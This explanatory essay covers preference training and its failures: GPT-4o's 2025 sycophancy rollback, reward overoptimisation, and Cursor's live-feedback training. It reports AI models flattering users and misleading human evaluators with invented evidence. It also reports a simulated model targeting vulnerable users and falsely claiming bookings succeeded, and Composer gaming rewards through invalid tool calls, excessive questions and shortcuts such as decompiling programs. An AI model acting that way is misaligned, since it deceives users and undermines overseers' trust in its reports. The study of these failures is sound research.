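Some sets of preferences cannot be expressed as scores. If one labeller ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The reward model can only give all three the same score. Rafailov and colleagues mention an alternative from the theory of learning by comparison, a policy that wins at least half the time against any other. Here it would pick each answer a third of the time, which avoids the contradiction but still relies on what the majority prefers.

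Much of the disagreement may be error rather than difference in taste, but the agreement rate cannot distinguish the two. Labellers with identical tastes who each chose the wrong answer 16 per cent of the time would agree on about 73 per cent of pairs, the rate Ouyang and colleagues found. Careful labellers whose tastes split 84 to 16 on every pair would agree equally often. Having several people label each comparison would help, but OpenAI had only one person label most of them to save money.

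Ouyang and colleagues also found that labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. This is reassuring about how well the model follows instructions, which nearly everyone wants, but less so about how it handles contested questions, because both groups came from the same suppliers. Among 19 labellers who answered a survey, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American, and three-quarters were under 35. The labellers also followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers.

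The researchers concede most of the objection. They say their model is fitted to a particular group of people and that no model can satisfy everyone's preferences at once. They suggest giving more weight to members of a minority when a text affects that minority, or training models that can adopt the preferences of different groups. Someone would still have to decide which groups count, and a model fitted to one group can affect others.

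For matters of style, a simpler remedy is for users to ask for what they want, such as a long answer. InstructGPT followed such requests better than GPT-3 did. This works less well for moral and political questions, where a user may not notice that the default answer reflects someone else's view. Liu, Shi and Sun still list differences between people among the problems that statisticians should work on.

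### Preference training in 2026

Developers now use preference training alongside verifiable rewards, as in DeepSeek-R1, where reward models covered only helpfulness and safety. Automatic checks can also produce preference data. Lambert describes pairing a correct answer to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one and marking the correct one as preferred. For instruction following, a program can prompt a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", then prompt it again without that condition. The program can mark the first poem as preferred without a person having to read either.

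AI judges have taken over much of the remaining comparison work. In one method, people write a list of principles and a language model decides which answer fits them better. Zhou and colleagues note that Anthropic had trained an early Claude model with such AI feedback. AI judges also replace people in testing. In the LIMA study, GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78 per cent of the time, while crowd workers agreed with each other 82 per cent of the time.

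Similar agreement rates can hide a consistent bias, however. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, until they also asked it to consider conciseness. Random human errors partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a policy trained on the choices of a judge with this bias would learn to be long-winded. Human raters also tend to favor length, though less strongly in this test.

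Many teams new to the method now use no human comparisons of their own, but the leading laboratories' practice is less clear. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

Specialists now do more of the remaining human work. OpenAI generally told its InstructGPT labellers to skip questions they lacked the expertise to judge, which worked when customers mostly wanted stories and summaries. As models improve, the useful comparisons are between two plausible answers to a hard problem, and a non-specialist may choose the one that sounds more confident. According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, and a laboratory has to book people for mathematics or coding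 weeks ahead. Apart from comparisons and work on the hardest problems, laboratories mainly pay people to write prompts.

These workers are paid for teaching, unlike Meta's employees, who got only their usual salaries. In the InstructGPT survey, 17 of the 19 respondents agreed that their pay was fair and none disagreed, though their employer ran the survey and fewer than half of the labellers replied. The published account doesn't mention giving them a share of later revenue from the models. OpenAI's customers, whose prompts supplied most of the material for the rankings, got a model that was better at the tasks they had submitted.

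## GPT-4o: when users' ratings rewarded flattery

OpenAI paid InstructGPT's labellers and told them what to look for in an answer. ChatGPT's users can also rate answers, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but they are unpaid and apply their own standards. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o trained partly on these ratings, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

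### What OpenAI changed

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post published just after the rollback, OpenAI blamed the episode on too much attention to short-term feedback. On 2 May 2025, it gave a fuller account of the training in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o's updates in the usual stages, first by imitation of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. To calculate the reward, engineers weighted and combined separate signals for whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked it, and whether it followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models' behaviour.

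The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. They included fresher data and better use of user feedback and memory (what ChatGPT keeps from a user's earlier conversations). One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

OpenAI's "early assessment" is that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so their ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

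Changes that are harmless separately can do damage together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20 per cent of the reward and the primary signal the rest, the candid answer still scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.66. If a second new signal gives the same scores as users' ratings and also makes up 20 per cent, leaving 60 per cent for the primary signal, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.64. Neither new signal would have reversed the order by itself.

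Neither post gives the real weights or compares the update with a version trained without the clicks, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed. It is also unclear how new this use of the ratings was, because the first post describes learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as normal practice, while the second calls the reward an addition. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, Willison (2025) was surprised that the company had apparently not used the clicks this way before, even though it had collected them for a couple of years.

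### Why the tests passed it

Before the release, OpenAI gave the model fixed tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

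Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the quantitative results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If training has put too much weight on users' immediate approval, the model will score well on a test of that approval. The testers' unease was better evidence because it didn't depend on what users had clicked.

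OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly. Besides flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night the company tried to limit the effects by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

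### From a click to a flattering model

A rating records whether a user approved of an answer when she read it. Suppose she asks whether an angry email to a colleague is fair, and the program tells her it is. She may click thumbs-up, send the email and regret it the next morning, but her thumbs-up stays in the data.

A slight preference for flattery among users is enough to produce a very flattering model. With the KL penalty described earlier, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose a candid answer and a flattering one start out equally likely, and users approve of the candid one 50 per cent of the time and the flattering one 55 per cent. If the reward is that approval rate and $\beta$ is 0.02, the flattering answer becomes $e^{2.5}$, or about 12, times as likely as the candid one, so the policy gives it 92 per cent of the time.

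In practice, training may stop well short of this best policy. But the example shows why the size of a bias in the ratings is a poor predictor of how much behaviour changes.

### When more optimisation makes things worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training keeps increasing an imperfect reward. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. They then trained policies to score well with the small models and tracked the gold model's score, which they treated as the true reward.

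The true reward rose at first and then fell, while the small models' scores continued to improve. For reinforcement learning, a simple formula fitted the true reward:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting model. The starting model's reward is defined as zero. The constant $a$ reflects how much optimisation helps, and $b$ reflects how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. The slope of the curve is $a - b - b\ln d$, so the true reward peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. It returns to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is always about 2.7 times as far from the starting model as the peak.

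With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the peak is near $d = 2.7$ and the return to zero near $d = 7.4$:

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 7 | 1.36 |
| 5.0 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0.00 |
| 9.0 | 81 | −0.89 |

Past a distance of 7.4, the policy is worse than the model it started from, although the reward model rates it higher than ever. (The formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite.)

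Larger reward models gave better results. The constant $a$ stayed about the same and $b$ shrank, so training could go further before doing harm. If $b$ fell from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example, the peak would move to $d = 4.5$ and its height would rise from 1.36 to 1.79. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) observes that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for the amount of data.

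They also found that a KL penalty did not raise the true reward the policy could reach at a given distance from the starting model. The penalty only made the policy settle earlier, much like stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Random noise in the reward model's scores does not readily explain why the true reward falls instead of levelling off. Suppose each score is the true quality plus random noise that varies just as much. An answer that scores two points above average is then, on average, one point better than average, so a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues prove that such noise cannot make the true reward decline if it is independent of the true quality, the true quality follows a bell curve, and the noise either follows one too or stays within narrow limits. The decline must therefore come from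 noise that breaks these conditions or from something else. One likely cause is that the reward model makes systematic mistakes about answers unlike those it learned from.

Methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, also have this problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits their results well, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the true reward. A different curve fitted about equally well, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

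The gold model was only an imitation of OpenAI's labellers, and it shared some of their flaws. The curve therefore shows the damage from a reward model's errors in predicting its judges' ratings, but not any damage from the judges' own errors, such as a flattered user's thumbs-up.

### Do people reward flattery?

About a year and a half before the GPT-4o update, Anthropic researchers tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy and found it in all of them (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*). When a user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. Those models are long out of date, but the researchers' analysis of preference data is still useful.

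They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public collection of human choices and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a formula that predicts the person's choice:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

Each $\phi_i$ is +1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ is the feature's influence. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with the difference in scores split into parts a person can read. This version correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

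Each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs consistently had one of the strongest effects, but people also rewarded truthfulness.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a convincing answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. The test was severe because each false answer was the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts.

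Reinforcement learning with this reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy in Claude 2. But Claude 2 was already sycophantic before this training, so human ratings cannot be the only cause. Using the reward model only to pick the best of several answers reduced some kinds of sycophancy.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) object that agreeing with a user is often right, because the user is often right. They had a language model judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. On a sample of 299 answers, its verdicts matched those of most human graders 92 per cent of the time.

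The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one:

| Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers playing users (HH-RLHF) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Real users of a public website (Chatbot Arena) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
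| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's general preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate, which undermines the simple account that human feedback teaches flattery. Their conclusion seems fair for paid annotators but is less reassuring about ratings from ChatGPT's users. Chatbot Arena's voters, who were the people most like those users, strongly favoured agreement on moral and personal questions where the user was wrong. Training can also amplify a weak average preference, as the example with 50 and 55 per cent approval showed.

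### Wrong answers that convince

A user who enjoys flattery may still suspect it, but a wrong answer that looks right is harder to defend against. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training produces such answers. They used small models, now well behind the best, on two tasks where they knew the correct result.

In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions. The researchers compared the same model before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task:

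| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted | Evaluators' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions; reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming; passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

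The models' answers were barely more correct than before. With the second reward, evaluators did worse than if they had flipped a coin.

The evaluators weren't being lazy, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the later programs. Most of them got worse, including 90 per cent of those judging programs, so a few gullible people do not explain the result.

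After training, the models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more plausible evidence. In one case, a model made up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set. The version written before training passed 58 per cent of the full set, and its faults were much easier to spot.

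Wen and colleagues deliberately used a crude programming reward to imitate a hurried human check, because their evaluators typically wrote only two or three simple tests. When they rewarded real correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from what the reward measured, not from reinforcement learning itself. People with more time or expertise would presumably have caught more of the errors, but few ChatGPT users spend ten minutes checking an answer before they rate it.

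### Finding the users who are easiest to please

A model usually has little information about a paid rater, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. A user's conversation, however, contains clues about the person who will rate the reply. About half a year before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) investigated what a model could do with such clues.

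Researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. After each round, they collected new conversations and ratings and trained the model again. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from individual answers marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs of answers to compare.

In simulated therapy sessions, some users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the model for giving it. The model soon learned to encourage them. Williams and colleagues then reduced these susceptible users to 2 per cent of the total. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

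Other simulated users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool was broken. Users disliked hearing about errors and could not see what the tool had done, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after this training. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. An average over thousands of ordinary questions is a poor way to detect a behaviour that appears with so few users.

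The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy sessions, even when these examples made up 75 per cent of the data. The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they were sure about New York in that weather.

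These results came from a simulation with users designed to be exploitable. They show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not that ChatGPT's training did. However, the GPT-4o update combined a reward for users' approval with better use of memory, which gives a model more information about each user.

### What flattering answers do to people

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticised sycophancy research for not studying how people perceive the models' answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues partly met this objection with *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a large study published in *Science* in March 2026. They first compared 11 models, including GPT-4o, with people, and found that the models approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often on average than people did.

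The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. The Decoder describes one person who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. Reddit's top answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

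In three experiments, 2,405 Americans received either answers that approved of their behaviour or answers that disapproved. In two of the experiments they imagined being in a dispute taken from the forum. In the third they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot, over eight rounds. The table compares people who received approval with those who did not:

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
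|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, answer labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Their own conflict, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Making the tone more neutral or labelling the advice as coming from an AI did not reduce these effects. Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received disapproval, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approval.

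People nevertheless rated the approving answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They trusted the model more and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. Some described it as objective or fair. A company that trains on ratings like these will reinforce the answers that made people less willing to apologise.

The experiments had no neutral group, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproval making people doubt themselves rather than flattery making them more certain. In the third experiment nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel justified. Cheng and colleagues also measured what people intended to do after a single exchange, and people don't always act on their intentions. Still, the effect appeared in all three experiments and in people with many different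 traits.

### Remedies, and sycophancy in 2026

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which is hard to measure well. Return visits are easy to count, but Cheng and colleagues found that flattery makes people more willing to return. Asking users weeks later whether the advice worked would be better, but it would be slower and many would not reply.

The company also said it would test for sycophancy before each release and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user trials looked good. It planned to give more weight to testers' impressions, invite volunteers to try some models early and publish fuller release notes. These promises address the failure directly, since the April tests didn't measure sycophancy and the testers had no power to stop the release. The simulated therapy sessions suggest that the new tests should include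 conversations with vulnerable users, because averages can hide what happens to them.

Written rules help only if training enforces them. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy before the update. Rules can also backfire when a language model uses them to grade answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model using grading instructions that emphasised values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. Among randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

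Mixing users' ratings with other rewards is probably the most practical remedy, since the ratings contain useful information. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. For questions with a checkable answer, a reward for correctness can outweigh a reward for pleasing the user. For other questions, Sharma and colleagues got less sycophantic answers by simply adding a request for truthfulness to the start of each conversation that the reward model scored when selecting answers. But a mixture works only while the rewards that discourage flattery have enough weight, and OpenAI believes that they lost too much of it in GPT-4o's training.

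OpenAI also promised users more control, including a choice of personalities, but recent tests suggest that personalisation can make models agree too readily. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement, with and without a profile of the user. Placing a matching profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation with a user also raised it, even when the conversation came from a different person, while a long stretch of unrelated analytical text slightly lowered it. The researchers did not retrain the models between the two conditions, so a chatbot could grow more agreeable as it learned about its users even if the company removed every thumbs-up from its training data.

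## Cursor: training on accepted and rejected code suggestions

Programmers who use Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, judge its suggestions as they work by accepting, ignoring or undoing each one, whereas ChatGPT's users have to stop and click to rate an answer. The company that makes the editor, usually called Cursor too, has used this implicit feedback as a reward to train Tab, which suggests the next edit as someone types, and Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks.

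### When Tab should stay silent

Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, for a total of more than 400 million requests a day. It predicts the user's next action, and the user presses the Tab key to accept. A wrong suggestion breaks the user's concentration, and sometimes the code doesn't show what they are about to do, so a good model also has to suggest nothing when its prediction is likely to be wrong.

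GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, used a separate filter to decide whether to show a suggestion. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that Copilot calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15 per cent. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains that Cursor wanted the suggestion model itself to learn to make this decision, because the model already had a detailed internal representation of the code.

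In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and silence earns 0. If the user has a probability $p$ of accepting, the average reward for showing the suggestion is:

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing a suggestion is therefore better than showing nothing only if $p$ is above 0.25. At $p = 0.4$, ten suggestions bring an average of four acceptances and six rejections, for a total reward of 3.0 − 1.5 = +1.5, or +0.15 each. At $p = 0.1$, they bring an average of one acceptance and nine rejections, for a total of 0.75 − 2.25 = −1.5, or −0.15 each. Engineers can set any other threshold $t$ by rewarding acceptance with $1 - t$ and rejection with $-t$. If Copilot's score estimates the chance of acceptance, as Jain suspects, its 15 per cent threshold would correspond to rewards of 0.85 and −0.15.

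Because the reward for silence is 0, the model in this simple version learns nothing directly from staying silent. Silence becomes more probable only because rejections make suggestions less probable. The model also has to keep showing some doubtful suggestions, because otherwise it can't learn that users would accept them.

### Why each update needs a new release

The policy gradient requires users' reactions to the current model's suggestions, so each update makes the recorded reactions out of date. If an update leads Tab to suggest whole functions where it used to finish single lines, the old records will contain hardly any reactions to whole functions, so they will be a poor guide to whether users want them.

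Cursor therefore releases each new checkpoint to users, collects on-policy data from it and calculates the next update from their reactions. In September 2025, one step took 1.5 to 2 hours. At its average rate, Tab handles 25 to 33 million requests in that time. According to Jain, most other developers train on fixed datasets or paid labellers' judgements and release a new model every few months.

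Live use also limits the choice of algorithm. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by comparing 16 answers to the same problem, but a programmer sees one suggestion and reacts to it once. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce Cursor's approach with a simplified form of PPO, which can learn from single responses. The team had too few real users, so a language model scored the suggestions from 0 to 10. Training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 of a model about 20 times its size. Because the same AI judge supplied the scores for training and testing, the result shows that the algorithm works but not that programmers would accept more of the suggestions.

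### Same help, fewer interruptions

Jain reports that Cursor's new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28 per cent higher accept rate. If that is a relative rise and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. The table shows what this would mean if the old accept rate had been 30 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration:

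| | Previous model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 |
| Accepted | 300 | 303 |
| Rejected | 700 | 487 |
| Total reward (simple version) | 50 | 106 |

In this example the reward doubles, mainly because the model learns when not to make a suggestion. Users have 30 per cent fewer bad suggestions to dismiss and accept almost exactly as much code.

Withholding suggestions probably doesn't explain the whole rise in the accept rate. Even if users would have rejected every suggestion that the new model withheld, the rate would have risen by only about 27 per cent (1/0.79 = 1.27). A real model also withholds some suggestions that users would have accepted, so the suggestions it showed had probably improved a little too. Cursor has not published the length of these suggestions, which would show whether each acceptance saved more typing than before.

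### What an accept rate leaves out

According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but had already realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions.

Suppose users accept 90 per cent of suggestions that finish a five-letter name and 30 per cent of suggestions that add a 300-character function. Under Cursor's simple reward, the average reward is 0.65 for the first kind and only 0.05 for the second. Yet the first kind yields an average of 4.5 accepted characters per suggestion, while the second yields 90. This is presumably why Cursor's real reward also depends on a suggestion's size.

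GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code. Its newer model raised that number by 20 per cent and the acceptance rate by 12 per cent. But rewarding length led an early version trained by reinforcement learning to pad its suggestions with comments, which are notes for human readers that don't affect what a program does. GitHub had to add a penalty for unnecessary comments.

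Neither measure shows whether the user read the code. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied this with 55 students on a first-year programming course at Temple University. The students had an hour to solve a standard exercise with Clover, a tool the researchers had built to resemble Copilot. Clover suggested one line at a time, and some of its suggestions were deliberately wrong, such as a line that lowered a counter the student needed to raise.

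Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with the Tab key also accepted a larger share of the planted errors (rank correlation 0.73, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly). Part of this correlation is automatic, because someone who accepts nearly everything will accept the errors too. But this is a problem for a company that trains on acceptances, because a Tab press partly reflects how careful the user is, and careless users supply more of the acceptances.

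The students also edited the code immediately after about half of their Tab presses. A log that recorded only the keypress would count all of those presses as approval. Students' acceptance rates were barely correlated with how many tests their finished programs passed (−0.10).

The participants were beginners working on one exercise, for credit that didn't depend on the result. Professionals who have to maintain their code probably read suggestions more carefully, though a planted-error test on professionals would be a better way to find out.

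### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer takes a request in ordinary language, reads the relevant files, edits them and runs commands. It learns mainly from simulated programming sessions, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it. In March 2026 they described how Cursor had begun to train Composer on real sessions as well:

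1. Users work with the current checkpoint, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. A training step adjusts the model's parameters.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that it has not become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and starts again.

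The whole cycle takes about five hours, which is possible because users typically respond within an hour of an edit. The rewards are noisy, so each round needs a large batch of data. Fresh data reduces the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by comparing versions among real users. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. Cursor reported these figures itself, without error ranges, sample sizes or starting values. It has enough traffic to detect small differences reliably, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

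Whether an edit survives is better evidence that it was useful than whether the user pressed Tab, because the user has had time to run the code. But the survival rate can rise without users benefiting. Suppose 80 of 100 edits survive, and the agent then stops attempting the ten riskiest, of which five would have survived. Its survival rate rises from 80 per cent to 83 per cent (75 of 90), a larger relative gain than Cursor reported, although users get five fewer useful edits. To rule this out, Cursor would also have to report how many edits each version made.

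### Two ways to avoid a bad score

That is not just a theoretical worry, because Composer found two ways to avoid punishment for work it was likely to get wrong.

The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to open a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those examples never received a negative reward.

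Suppose, for illustration, that success scores +1 and failure −1, and that Composer has a 20 per cent chance of completing a task. An honest attempt scores −0.6 on average, while a broken call scores 0. Tab learned to stay silent through the same arithmetic, but what was useful for Tab is harmful here. Composer need not intend to cheat, because punishing honest failures is enough to make unpunished behaviour more likely. Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as failures, so that they score −1, which is worse than the average for an honest attempt.

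Clarifying questions were harder to handle because they are often useful. If a user asks for "a faster search" in a program with three search functions, the agent should ask which one she means. But part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Because of a quirk in the reward, this incentive never reversed, and Jackson and colleagues say the editing rate would have fallen steeply if they had not intervened. They noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward until the behaviour stabilised, but they have not published the new formula.

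### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more to exploit, since any step from data collection to the reward calculation can contain a loophole. But they argue that a model is less likely to succeed in exploiting these loopholes, because real users want working code and are less forgiving, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. They add that if the reward measures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

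This last step assumes that the reward captures what users want, but reward hacking happens when it does not. Cursor's own examples also give the argument little support. Users' annoyance could not have corrected the broken tool calls, because Cursor was discarding those examples. In the case of the clarifying questions, real users were involved throughout, and training still made the model's behaviour worse until the engineers intervened.

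Monitoring also works in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes exercises in which Composer had to rebuild a feature that an agent had deleted from a working program. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out how the deleted function had been declared. In another, it reconstructed an outside software library by decompiling the finished program files. Cursor found both cases with automated monitoring tools.

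Real users still help catch failures that they notice and dislike straight away. Someone whose agent keeps asking pointless questions may complain or give up, and either reaction provides evidence that a simulation would lack. Users are much less helpful when a failure is pleasant, like GPT-4o's flattery, or hidden, like the faulty programs that students approved in Wen and colleagues' experiment. A flaw in code may surface months after a five-hour training cycle has rewarded it. The argument therefore justifies using live feedback as an extra check, but not relying on it alone to catch the failures of live training. A hack that develops in live training also affects customers before anyone fixes it.

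### How much came from simulated practice

Live feedback probably accounts for a small part of what Composer can do. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases of training, neither of which used live feedback. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, a roughly trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and trained it further on a large collection of text, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on simulated tasks that resembled real Cursor sessions as closely as possible.

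| Model | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, the starting model | 36.0 | 47.3 | 65.1 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 47.9 | 65.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 73.7 |

All of these scores come from Cursor's own tests. The two phases added 25 points to the starting model's score on CursorBench. Cursor has not published a CursorBench gain from live training, so nobody can calculate exactly how much each kind of training contributed, but a 2 or 3 per cent change in how users respond looks small by comparison.

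The 25-point gain on CursorBench may overstate the general improvement, because the tasks come from Cursor's own engineers and Composer 2, unlike Kimi K2.5, had been trained with Cursor's tools. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software bugs, Composer 2 scored almost the same as the 73.0 that Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5. The gain on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line tasks, is more convincing, at about 11 points over Moonshot's reported figure.

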